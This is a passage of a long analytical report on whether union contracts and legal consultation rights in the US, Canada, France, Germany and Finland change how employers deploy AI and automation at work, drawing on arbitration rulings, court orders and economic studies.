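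Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership in conservation groups, so the restraint depends on that threat. Lyon, one of the model's creators, argues in the *Regulation* article that preempting regulation through voluntary action is unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find the action inadequate can still campaign with the resources they have saved.

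That reassurance depends on the residents knowing v and being able to resume their campaign later as easily as before. If they believe that a new committee will produce changes worth 7 and it produces none, they give up a campaign worth 6 and get nothing. If they accept terms that make campaigning harder, raising K from 4 to 9, voluntary cuts worth 1 are enough to stop them from campaigning. A consultation promise can raise K in this way when it comes with a bar on strikes or, as Harvard's memo would, requires the union to withdraw its proposed clause.

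The residents weigh only their own gains and losses, but a law might also protect people downstream who cannot organize. If the law is worth 20 to the people downstream and the voluntary cuts are worth only 12, preempting the law leaves them 8 worse off, even though the residents are content.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a contest over time between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Without a regulator, it helps activists and hurts the firm. With an active regulator, it hurts activists and helps the firm, because the firm uses self-regulation to head off public rules. By that logic, a voluntary promise helps activists most where they have little prospect of a law, and may hurt them where a law is close.

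Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known voluntary program, combined restraint with consultation. The industry created it after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American trade association later required its members to comply with it. The program included codes of practice, performance indicators and a national community advisory panel. Lyon lists preventing government intervention among its main aims. In the model's terms, the codes could raise v by changing how plants operate, but the panel could raise v only if its advice led to such changes.

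### What would show that a promise defused pressure

Showing that a consultation promise defused pressure would require evidence that people dropped a demand, called off a strike or withdrew a bill because of the offer, and that the company deployed what it would have deployed anyway. If the deployment changed, the challengers may have made a reasonable trade, and the case belongs with Gamson's full responses.

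It is hard to prove from timing alone that an offer of consultation weakened demand for stronger rules. A union may drop a demand on AI to get more pay, or because its members never cared much about it. Sometimes the weaker measure comes only after the stronger one has failed. The Clinton administration abandoned its proposed energy tax in 1993 and then turned to voluntary climate programs, so the introduction of those programs cannot explain why the tax failed. The expectation of them may still have contributed, since Lyon argues that an industry fights a bill harder if it expects a favorable voluntary program to follow.

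Comparing similar workplaces would help show whether consultation weakens demand for stronger rules. Suppose unions at ten similar hospitals demand a ban on software that assigns shifts without human approval, and five of the hospitals offer a monthly committee instead. Within a year, four of those five unions have dropped the demand, compared with one of the other five, and all ten hospitals have installed the software on the original schedule and with the original settings. That would be good evidence that the committees weakened demand for the ban, especially if the unions gave the committee as their reason in their minutes. The evidence would be weaker if the hospitals had offered committees only where the union was already too weak to strike.

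A year of follow-up may also be too short. Members who accept a committee may be angrier a year later if it has changed nothing, or may use what they learned there to organize a better campaign. A researcher who stopped collecting data after the first contract would record both as cases where consultation weakened demand for stronger rules.

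## What have union contracts in North America secured when AI is introduced?

Most American union members do not report even a right to notice when their employer brings in software to track or manage them. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. From a list of requirements a contract might place on employers that use electronic monitoring or automated tracking, 38 percent of members reported at least one. The most common was notice before the employer introduces a new tool, which 23 percent reported. Eighteen percent reported a right to an explanation of how the employer will use the data, and 12 percent a right to correct it. Another 42 percent did not know what their contract required.

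These figures measure what members believe about their contracts, and some of those beliefs are probably wrong. Among members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 percent reported at least one such term, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. It would be surprising if unions had become worse at winning these terms while monitoring was spreading. Members might know older contracts better, but Hertel-Fernandez doubts that this fully explains the gap, because the pattern varies by type of term.

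About half the members said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs, but only 38 percent said they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Roughly a quarter understood the tools but felt they had no influence over them. Workers who have only a right to notice could easily end up in that position.

Even so, members who reported a right to notice were more likely to feel they had influence, while those who reported limits on what data the employer could collect were not. The answers may partly measure whether people feel included, as the experiments on voice would predict. If they measured only control, this result would be odd, since a limit restricts an employer more than notice does.

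Members whose unions had prepared to strike during the last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a contract term on these tools. The link persisted after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for sector, union and members' demographics, but it doesn't show that preparing to strike wins such terms. A well-organized union may both prepare to strike and win such terms, and an employer that installs intrusive software may provoke both. Strike preparation may also teach members what is in their contract. The gap was about the same size for unions that invited members to bargaining sessions, where they would learn about the contract too.

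### The two tools at Politico

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News enforced a notice clause that was stronger than most. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A separate term required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

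Politico launched two AI products without giving notice. "Live Summaries" put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. Nobody edited the summaries, and the company did not correct their errors. The Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers that cited the journalists' work, also without editorial review.

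The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and took the dispute to arbitration when management did not resolve it. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. After months of negotiating a remedy with the union, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

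For these two products, the result was as strong as a ban, but the notice clause probably explains only part of it. If the contract had required only notice and bargaining, Politico could have done both and relaunched the same tools. Under the oversight rule, however, unedited reports would have broken the contract no matter how much notice the company gave. To keep the Report-Builder, Politico would have had to pay editors to check every report a subscriber requested, which would have removed much of the reason for automating the reports.

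The notice clause helped the union win because a missing notice is easy to prove, while adequate oversight is open to argument. The duty to bargain may also have strengthened the union's position in the talks over the remedy. Those talks led to the shutdown, though Politico may have had commercial reasons to drop products that made embarrassing mistakes. Both accounts of the case come from the union.

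The clause did not delay either launch, and the ruling came more than a year after the convention and the debate. Some French courts have suspended AI tools until the employer finished consulting, but the PEN Guild waited fifteen months from its first grievance for a decision. A promise of 60 days' notice delays deployment only if the employer obeys it or someone can enforce it quickly.

### Synthetic actors

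The contract that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won from the Hollywood studios in 2023, after a long strike, covers "synthetic performers", which are AI-generated characters not based on any real actor. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin for members, says that a company wanting to use one in place of an actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration", which could include payment. One heading in the bulletin refers to the union granting consent, but the duty it describes is only to notify and bargain. The contract does require an individual actor's consent in one situation, when a company uses the actor's name and a facial feature in a prompt to create a character with that recognizable feature.

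In the 2026 talks, people expected SAG-AFTRA to propose what the industry called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever it would have paid a human for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the idea a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had resisted AI terms on the same ground in 2023, before the strike. British Columbia's employers made a similar argument, that AI was moving too fast.

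The two sides announced a tentative four-year agreement on 2 May 2026, and the union sent it to members for a vote. Under it, a producer may not give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the production. The producer must notify the union, bargain and prove that value. If they cannot agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

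This improves on the 2023 terms by adding a test that a producer can fail and a penalty for failing it. But the two sides did not define "significant additional value". The comparison is still demanding, because the synthetic performer must add value over a digital replica of a union member as well as over the member in person. To use a replica, the producer needs the actor's consent and must pay the actor. A producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human would therefore have to explain why a digital replica of a stunt performer wouldn't do.

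The commitment is also worded more softly than a ban. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum of understanding in which producers state that they do not "intend" to use synthetic performers in human roles without such value. The right to seek damages suggests that the parties meant the commitment to be enforceable, but an arbitrator will have to decide how much a statement of intention requires of producers.

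Whether a producer gains financially by using a synthetic performer depends heavily on the size of the damages. Suppose a human would be paid $50,000 for a role and a synthetic performer costs $10,000, a saving of $40,000. If the union wins half of its cases and the arbitrator awards the lost wage, the producer expects to pay $25,000 and is still $15,000 ahead, before counting any delay. If the usual award is twice the wage, the expected payment is $50,000 and the producer loses $10,000. The abandoned tax would have cost $50,000 every time, with no need to prove anything. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which would also be expensive for a production with a fixed shooting schedule.

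SAG-AFTRA probably cannot strike over the test before the contract expires in 2030. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Teamsters v. Lucas Flour* (1962), a union that agrees to settle a type of dispute through final and binding arbitration generally gives up the right to strike over it during the contract, even without an explicit no-strike clause. The union could keep that right by writing an exception into the contract, but the published descriptions of the deal mention only arbitration and no such exception.

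Neither version of the rule has had a real test. In 2024 the union knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers, and two years later the studios still called the prospect hypothetical. The absence of synthetic stars so far is therefore poor evidence that either contract deterred studios from using them.

### Licensing scripts for AI training

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, reached a four-year agreement with the studios in April 2026. The agreement kept the 2023 AI terms, including the union's right to meet with each company at least twice a year about its use of generative AI. It also added a requirement to give notice about the sale of scripts as training data.

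The new duty in the WGA (2026) contract text applies only when a company "grants a license" to an unaffiliated third party, in return for payment, to train a commercially available public AI system on writers' work so that the system can create new material. The company must then notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

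The clause does not apply when a studio trains its own model on its scripts, licenses them to an affiliate, or licenses them for a system that the public cannot use. It also sets no deadline for the notice, so a company can apparently send it after signing the license. The WGA's summary for members describes new requirements "should the companies seek to license" scripts, which could suggest an earlier warning, but the summary also states that the contract text prevails if the two differ.

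On the scale of rights, the clause provides notice followed by a right to talk. The writers cannot block a license, and the words "if any" leave open whether they will be paid. But the clause preserves the union's rights under federal labor law, specifically its right to seek information it needs to enforce the AI article. Unlike Harvard's memorandum, it does not require the union to give up any claim in return.

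### A joint task force at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital operator, went further than Hollywood in organizing discussion of AI. In August 2025 it settled AI terms with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. The resulting text, *AI and Technology* (2025), creates a task force of five labor and five management members. They are to share information about planned AI systems, discuss projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and recommend how to develop and introduce them. Nothing in the text requires Kaiser to wait for the task force's recommendations or follow them.

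The agreement also lets Kaiser's more than 3,500 "unit-based teams" propose uses for AI and provides them with training in innovation. In these teams, workers and managers from the same department meet to improve how they work. Kaiser must also inform the union, "per local practice", of new AI that monitors productivity or performance. The union can dispute a breach only under the relevant local contract.

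Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the negotiations for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. The hardest argument was over what it meant to involve workers early, or "at inception". Union representatives wanted to take part when Kaiser first defined a problem and considered possible tools. Managers agreed in principle that early involvement could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, when Kaiser would usually have chosen the product already.

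Managers had practical reasons for resisting. Kaiser's departments and regions buy much of their technology separately, some of the information is confidential, and pilots can start almost anywhere. One manager warned that promising involvement at inception would lead to grievances, because nobody could say exactly when a project had begun. That is a fair objection to the word "inception" but a less convincing one to early involvement, since the two sides could have chosen an easily identified date, such as the day Kaiser asks vendors for bids or signs a purchase contract. Their final text refers to "early engagement" without specifying when it begins, and says that employee input "may include" problem identification and design.

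Kochan and colleagues make a substantial case for the agreement. Workers described tools that Kaiser had bought or installed before consulting them, and that then disrupted their work or added paperwork. If consulted earlier, workers could point out such faults while they are easy to fix, which would also help management move quickly, as it wants to. The task force and the teams give workers repeated chances to influence decisions, whereas ordinary bargaining happens once every few years. The plan also builds on a labor-management partnership that dates from 1997 and has already dealt with electronic medical records.

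A separate agreement, negotiated early in the partnership and still in force, also protects Kaiser's workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. This may partly explain why the AI talks spent little time on job security. The protection also gives workers less reason to keep quiet about how they do their jobs, so a hospital that copied the task force without it might learn much less from its staff.

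There are also good reasons for doubt, and Kochan and colleagues raise several of them. They write that the opening statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Few of the managers at the table made decisions about technology, and some told the researchers privately that they saw little value in the joint committees Kaiser already had. When union members asked for an inventory of the AI tools in use, managers said it might not be feasible. The unions also suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but management objected that those committees handle financial and confidential matters.

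The researchers had some ties to the parties they studied. Before the talks, Kochan presented a plan for worker involvement to leaders on both sides and suggested creating the group that negotiated the AI terms. Both sides had the right to review a draft of the study and suggest changes. The team sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, so its account of management's motives is partly guesswork.

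Little of the agreement was in place by mid-2026. Pay negotiations had broken down, and the unions struck for five days in October 2025. One of them struck again for four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining that February and settled separately with each local union in March, attaching the AI terms to each contract. It then had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force. In July, Kochan and colleagues still listed the launch as a next step. The regions also had yet to choose a body to handle the teams' ideas, although the agreement required regional councils to assign responsibility for this part of the plan by 1 April. The agreement had survived a bitter pay dispute, which counts in its favor, but there was no record yet of it changing a deployment.

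### A ban on the docks

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have binding limits as well as a procedure. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), reached a six-year contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), after a three-day strike in fall 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that members ratified it in February 2025 with nearly 99 percent in favor.

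The contract text, published by USMX, forbids fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment until the contract ends. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload vessels. An employer cannot override these bans by giving notice or holding discussions.

Other new technology must go through a procedure before the employer may buy it. The employer notifies the union in writing, and the local parties have 120 days to negotiate staffing and protections for workers. The employer may run a demonstration for about 30 days during the talks. If the talks fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle what remains, and unresolved issues go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The procedure could therefore take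 210 days, plus time for hearings, if a system is contested. The employer can skip these steps for minor technology, but only if the union's co-chair on the committee agrees that it won't affect jobs or hours.

The rule about buying is important because it requires talks before the employer has spent its money. Suppose a crane system costs $10 million and would bring a terminal $12 million in benefits, but the talks add $3 million in staffing costs. An employer that hasn't bought the system would lose $1 million by going ahead, so it drops the plan. If it had already paid and couldn't resell the cranes, it would still gain $9 million by switching the system on. Politico's clause required notice before the company introduced a tool, so the company could give notice after paying for it.

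The union can also request an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure, and it chooses the auditor jointly with USMX. A terminal that the audit finds in violation must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. If a terminal is in violation and refuses to acknowledge it, the union may withhold labor. The published accounts of the SAG-AFTRA deal do not mention an exception of this kind.

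But the strictest ban may not cover the technology employers most wanted. The previous contract already prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, according to S&P Global (2023), so the 2024 strike preserved that rule rather than creating it. The union was especially worried about semi-automated cranes, and the new contract allows many of them. Employers may install remotely operated yard cranes, with at least one operator per crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* counts guaranteed jobs alongside partial automation as the main gain on technology.

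The definition of full automation is also narrow, because a terminal where one person supervises dozens of machines might not be "devoid of human interaction". The staffing minimum prevents that arrangement for yard cranes. For other equipment, the union would have to rely on negotiation and the arbitrator, who can settle the terms of a new system over the union's objections.

There is some evidence that the ban changes what ports build. In Southern California, which the ILA contract does not cover, the Long Beach Container Terminal uses autonomous trucks and cranes that fully replace human operators. Labor Notes credits the ILA contract with keeping such systems out of the eastern ports. But ports also differ in traffic, land and rebuilding costs, so some eastern terminals might not have automated fully even without the ban.

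### A notice clause refused in Ontario

Unlike dockworkers, who could stop trade to defend their terms, hospital workers in Ontario cannot legally strike. When they and their employers fail to agree on a contract, arbitrators write it. This is called interest arbitration, and it differs from the kind in the Politico case, where an arbitrator decides whether someone broke an existing contract.

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked one such board to require hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The three-member board refused on 17 August 2026, in a ruling that covered 14,000 allied and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board saw no need to change the contract's article on technological change, which it considered broad enough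 to cover changes related to AI.

The ruling shows how hard it can be for a union that cannot strike to win even a right to notice. But AI was one of about twenty non-wage issues before the board, and the union might have pushed harder on it in direct talks. The union can still cite the board's reading of the article if a hospital later argues that an AI system is not a technological change under the contract. That reading could help the union more than a weak new clause would, if the article imposes strong duties.

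OPSEU had asked for a broader duty to give notice whenever a hospital anticipates using AI, which would cover even a small trial that changes nobody's job. An article on technological change may apply only once a system has a significant effect on employees, and by then the hospital may already have chosen it. The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which represents nearly 310,000 workers in Ontario, is also seeking binding limits, including bans on emotion recognition and on decisions about employees made entirely by AI. In its 2025 bargaining guide, it tells local unions that no single AI clause can protect workers and advises them to build up protections across the whole contract over several rounds of bargaining.

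## Do legal rights to be consulted at work change what employers deploy?

A French company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before introducing new technology, as Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* explains. This goes further than the notice that Ontario's hospital staff failed to win. The employer chairs the council, known as the CSE (*comité social et économique*), and employees elect its representatives. Because the right is statutory, unions don't have to bargain for it or give up a claim in return.

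The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre set out the main rules in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026). The employer must consult the council before deciding, and must provide precise written information and enough time to study it. If anything is missing, the council can ask a judge to order its release. The council then gives an opinion, which the employer doesn't have to follow but must answer with reasons.

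The council may also hire an expert to study a new technology, with the employer paying 80 percent of the fee. It normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it hires an expert. After that, the law treats silence as a negative opinion, so the council can't block a project by refusing to answer. In the earlier decision rule, the standstill raises D, the cost of waiting, but usually by only a month or two of lost gains.

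### Four rulings on AI tools

French judges have mostly applied these rules to AI in summary proceedings, where a judge can quickly stop an obvious breach of the law without settling the whole dispute. Higher courts could still disagree.

In the earliest case, a company told its council in January 2024 that it planned to deploy several AI applications, and argued that it had to inform the council but not consult it. The council sued in June. The company opened a consultation in September, but the council went back to court in November because employees were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them. On 14 February 2025 the Nanterre court held that this testing was a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation closed, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, an article by CMS, a law firm that advises employers. Some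 of the tools had been running for months (CMS, *Intelligence artificielle*).

Infopro Digital, France's largest trade-press group, argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The Créteil court rejected this on 15 July 2025. It found that tools for transcribing interviews and for summarizing and writing articles were likely to affect journalists' working conditions. According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, no French judge had previously expressly classified an AI tool as new technology under the statute.

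The court suspended the use of AI tools at two Infopro subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, but let management's working groups on AI continue. The company faced a €1,000 penalty for each day it disobeyed and owed each council €5,000 in damages, the staff representatives reported in SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative à Gisi*.

The third case concerned CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees. Two of its business units used a program called Whoz to record employees' skills and generate their CVs. When the license was about to expire, CS Group chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, and informed the council without consulting it. The company argued that Whoz already used AI and that the new programs did much the same things.

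The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre largely accepted those facts but ruled against the company on 29 January 2026. The new programs would cover every employee instead of two units, and managers would use the data in annual reviews, which they had not done with Whoz. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that effects on work now count for more than whether the technology is new. This test is sensible because an old program can matter much more to employees once their appraisals depend on it.

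The order's penalties were modest, at no more than €90,000 in total, or about €40 per employee. CS Group would owe €500 a day if it failed to open a consultation and another €500 a day if it failed to suspend the programs, each for at most 90 days. A company that expected large gains from a system might prefer to pay, although the council could ask for a new penalty and obstructing a works council is a criminal offense. CS Group had already paused the deployment while it waited for the ruling.

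Employers have also won in court. On 10 February 2026 the Paris court held that a company did not have to consult its council about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant. The company was offering it to volunteers in a four-month trial, with training. The judge found that the tool's effect on working conditions was very limited because the project did not target particular tasks or jobs. The judge also found that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

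The council in that case relied on the rule about major changes to working conditions, not the one about new technology. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* argues that the council would have lost under either rule because it identified no concrete effect on workers. Another judge might disagree, since the Créteil court readily found likely effects on journalists.

The Nanterre and Paris rulings on trials are compatible if the outcome depends on a trial's length and scale. A short, voluntary trial can improve a consultation, since employees who have used a tool can report its mistakes. But an employer that trains staff and reorganizes work during the trial will have spent much of the project's money before it hears the council. The dockworkers' contract avoids this problem by requiring talks before the purchase.

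### What Infopro did after consulting

Infopro's case has the fullest public record of what happened after a suspension, though most of it comes from staff representatives. They complained in SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) that the company interpreted the order narrowly. It switched off only ChatGPT and a tool called Digi, and not until late August, six weeks after the ruling.

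The consultation began in late September. The councils' expert spent two months on the study, judged the company's plan largely incomplete, and found employees poorly informed and untrained. Both councils gave negative opinions. Management refused to adopt an AI charter or to consult regularly as the tools spread, but it promised a training plan, which the representatives feared would be too small. By 9 December, management had announced that both tools were available again.

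That first standstill therefore mainly suspended the tools for about three months. They came back with a promise of training but no new limits on their use. The councils did gain two detailed reports on how their colleagues worked with AI.

In May 2026 Infopro announced it would cut all 19 sub-editor posts at the two subsidiaries and create five posts for editors working with AI across 26 titles. It justified the cuts partly by technological change, which French law accepts as a ground for layoffs. The representatives pointed out in SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026) that the company had spent months denying that AI was a new technology.

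Infopro started the layoff procedure before it had finished testing the software. A union delegate who watched the first demonstration said that the tool's "fact-checking" only highlighted facts in the text and that its rewriting made the article longer (Bouvines, 2026, *A Infopro, l'IA serait génératrice de chômage*).

A layoff plan involves the state as well as the works council. In July the regional labor administration ordered Infopro to supply missing documents, including an account of how articles were checked before and after the reorganization. It also urged the company to extend the procedure by at least a month, not counting August. The representatives reported in SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026) that Infopro postponed the meeting at which Groupe Moniteur's council was due to give its opinion.

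Gisi's council returned to the Créteil court the same month, arguing that the company had not measured how much work the software would shift to the remaining journalists, even though management admitted that people would have to check the output. In mid-September the court suspended the reorganization and the eight layoffs planned at Gisi, as Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026) also reported. Before going ahead, Infopro must test the tool under real conditions and produce trial issues that show which sub-editing tasks the tool can and cannot do. If Infopro disobeys, it faces a penalty of €8,000 a day for three months, or about €720,000, according to Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*.

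The September order constrains Infopro more than the 2025 order did. Under the earlier order, the company could use its tools again once it had held the meetings and received the opinions, whether or not they were favorable. Now it has to produce evidence about the software, and bad test results would give the council grounds for another challenge. The council based its new case on risks to employees' health and safety, so the ruling does more than remedy a skipped consultation. But the council used an expert's study to prove those risks, so the consultation procedure gave employees evidence they could use to enforce a different duty.

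In October the courts had sided with the staff "for now", according to *Médias : la bataille des salariés d'Infopro contre l'agent IA de la direction* (Monnier, 2026), but the outcome is still open. If the trial issues go well, Infopro may still replace the sub-editors, in which case the second standstill will also have only delayed deployment.

### Germany's stronger but narrower right

German works councils have two rights over new technology, one of which is a right to be consulted. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform the council in good time about planned technical systems and about planned working procedures and processes, which since 2021 have expressly included the use of AI. The employer must also discuss these plans with the council early enough to take its suggestions into account. An employer that fails to provide the information risks a fine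 of at most €10,000.

Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council codetermination, a share in the decision itself, over systems designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system that can monitor employees, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. The rule covers many AI tools because so much workplace software records who did what and when. The employer may not introduce such a system without an agreement, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that tries.

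If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and its decision replaces their agreement. The board has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, who votes only if a first vote produces no majority. Codetermination is slightly weaker than a consent right because the board can approve a system over the council's objections. But a German employer, unlike a French one, can't go ahead with its plan after only consulting the council.

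Suppose a call center wants software that scores each agent's tone of voice, and the council refuses. The board might allow team averages for training but forbid individual scores and any use in discipline. The employer would get the software, but with much less power over individual agents.

The right is also narrower than the French one because it depends on monitoring. In January 2024, the Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed and so could not use the tool to monitor them. The French right depends on effects on working conditions, so the Créteil court could suspend the use of ChatGPT at Infopro. A German works council may therefore have a strong right over a program that logs keystrokes but only a right to be consulted about one that could make half the staff redundant.

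Research on call centers suggests that codetermination changes how managers use technology. Virginia Doellgast compared American and German telecommunications call centers and found that German works councils used their rights to restrict the monitoring of individual agents, while American unions had less success. In a 2023 study of telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway, Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady found that worker representatives in both countries had negotiated limits on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work.

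These are case studies of large companies with well-organized workforces, and data protection law also strengthened the representatives' position. The results may not hold at a small company with an inexperienced council. Doellgast's earlier comparison also describes how employers can get around the right by moving calls to subcontractors with weaker representation or none.

### The Finnish natural experiment

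German works councils have binding powers as well as consultation rights, so their record can't show what consultation achieves by itself. A Finnish reform provides a better test. From 1991, it gave employees of firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation in company decision-making. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) estimates the reform's effects on firms and workers.

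The law let companies and workers negotiate the form of representation. If talks failed, workers could claim 20 percent of the seats on a board or management body, and the company chose which one. In an early survey, most of the firms with representation put workers' representatives on the management team, but fewer than 2 percent of these firms gave them a vote there. Representatives on boards of directors often did have votes, so the reform gave some representatives authority as well as a voice.

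Representatives say they have little power. Harju and colleagues report that fewer than 5 percent of the 111 representatives surveyed in 2020 thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One told the researchers that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided".

The study compares firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the smaller firms from the change in the larger ones:

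effect = (larger firms after − larger firms before) − (smaller firms after − smaller firms before).

Suppose annual layoffs rose from 10 to 14 percent in the larger firms during a recession, and from 10 to 16 percent in the smaller ones. The estimated effect of the reform would be 4 − 6 = −2 percentage points, even though layoffs rose in both groups. This method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reform. Harju and colleagues found that the two groups had moved in parallel before it.

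The table gives the main estimates for being in the larger group. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity | +7 percent | 3 |
| Employees leaving for nonemployment each year | −2.2 percentage points | 0.7 |
| Employees moving to another job each year | −0.7 percentage points | 1.0 |
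| Employees' own ratings of job quality | +0.15 standard deviations | 0.09 |
| Employees over 40 with long sickness absences | −0.2 percentage points | 0.3 |

The clearest result is that moves into nonemployment, which mostly reflect layoffs, fell by about 13 percent of their usual rate. The simple comparison understates the effect of the right because some firms in the larger group had shrunk below 150 employees and some in the smaller group had grown past that size. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to 5.7 percentage points and roughly doubles the estimated productivity gain.

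The productivity result is less secure. In a 2021 version of the study, Harju and colleagues noted that the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in other specifications. Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the researchers still found a significant fall in layoffs, but they did not count productivity among even the marginally significant results.

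Still, the fall in layoffs is rare causal evidence that a right consisting mostly of discussion can change what employers do. The representatives named avoiding layoffs as one of their main goals, and some described working with management to save jobs. One explanation, which fits the theory of information sharing, is that workers who have seen the company's figures are more willing to believe it is in trouble and help find another way to save money.

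Finland was also in a deep recession, in which unemployment rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 percent. Worker voice may save fewer jobs when a profitable company cuts posts because software has become cheaper, as the representatives at Infopro say theirs did. Such a company has no bad news to share and may not want an alternative to the cuts.

Most Finnish workplaces already had shop-floor representatives who could delay changes but not stop them. The reform added a second channel, closer to top management, so the experiment also did not compare consultation with no consultation. In 2008, Finland extended shop-floor representation to firms with 20 to 29 employees, and the effects were small. The study did not measure limits on technology, so it can't show whether representatives ever persuaded a company to reject a machine or use it differently.

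### Does representation slow automation?

Capital per worker rose slightly, if at all, in the Finnish data, which show no sign that giving workers power discouraged investment. Economists have long worried that it would, because workers could demand a share of the returns once a company has paid for its machines. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a stronger form of representation in Germany, where a 1994 reform ended workers' seats on the supervisory boards of certain new companies. Companies that still had to give workers seats ended up with more capital than those that were exempt.

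Evidence on particular technologies is mixed. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and AI-based data analysis. Using German data from 2016, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology on average. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology.

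That exception suggests that councils distinguish between machines. A robot that lifts heavy parts spares workers' backs, while a tablet that times each task mainly helps the supervisor. A council with any influence would probably welcome the robot and resist the tablet. However, both studies report associations, which may partly reflect differences between workplaces with and without representatives that the statistical controls did not remove. A company that wants to automate might also encourage a council in order to win employees' cooperation.

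Adoption figures also don't measure the kind of change Doellgast and her colleagues found in call centers. A survey that records only whether a workplace uses speech analysis would count a center that scores every agent the same as one whose works council has limited the software to team averages.

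## Does environmental impact assessment change which projects are built?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the likely effects of a project and hear objections before deciding whether to build a dam, for example, or permit a railroad. The agency then makes the decision itself, much as a French employer does after consulting its works council. Since 1970, agencies have written thousands of these studies and opponents have challenged many of them in court, so the record is much longer than it is for AI clauses in union contracts.

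### From proposal to decision

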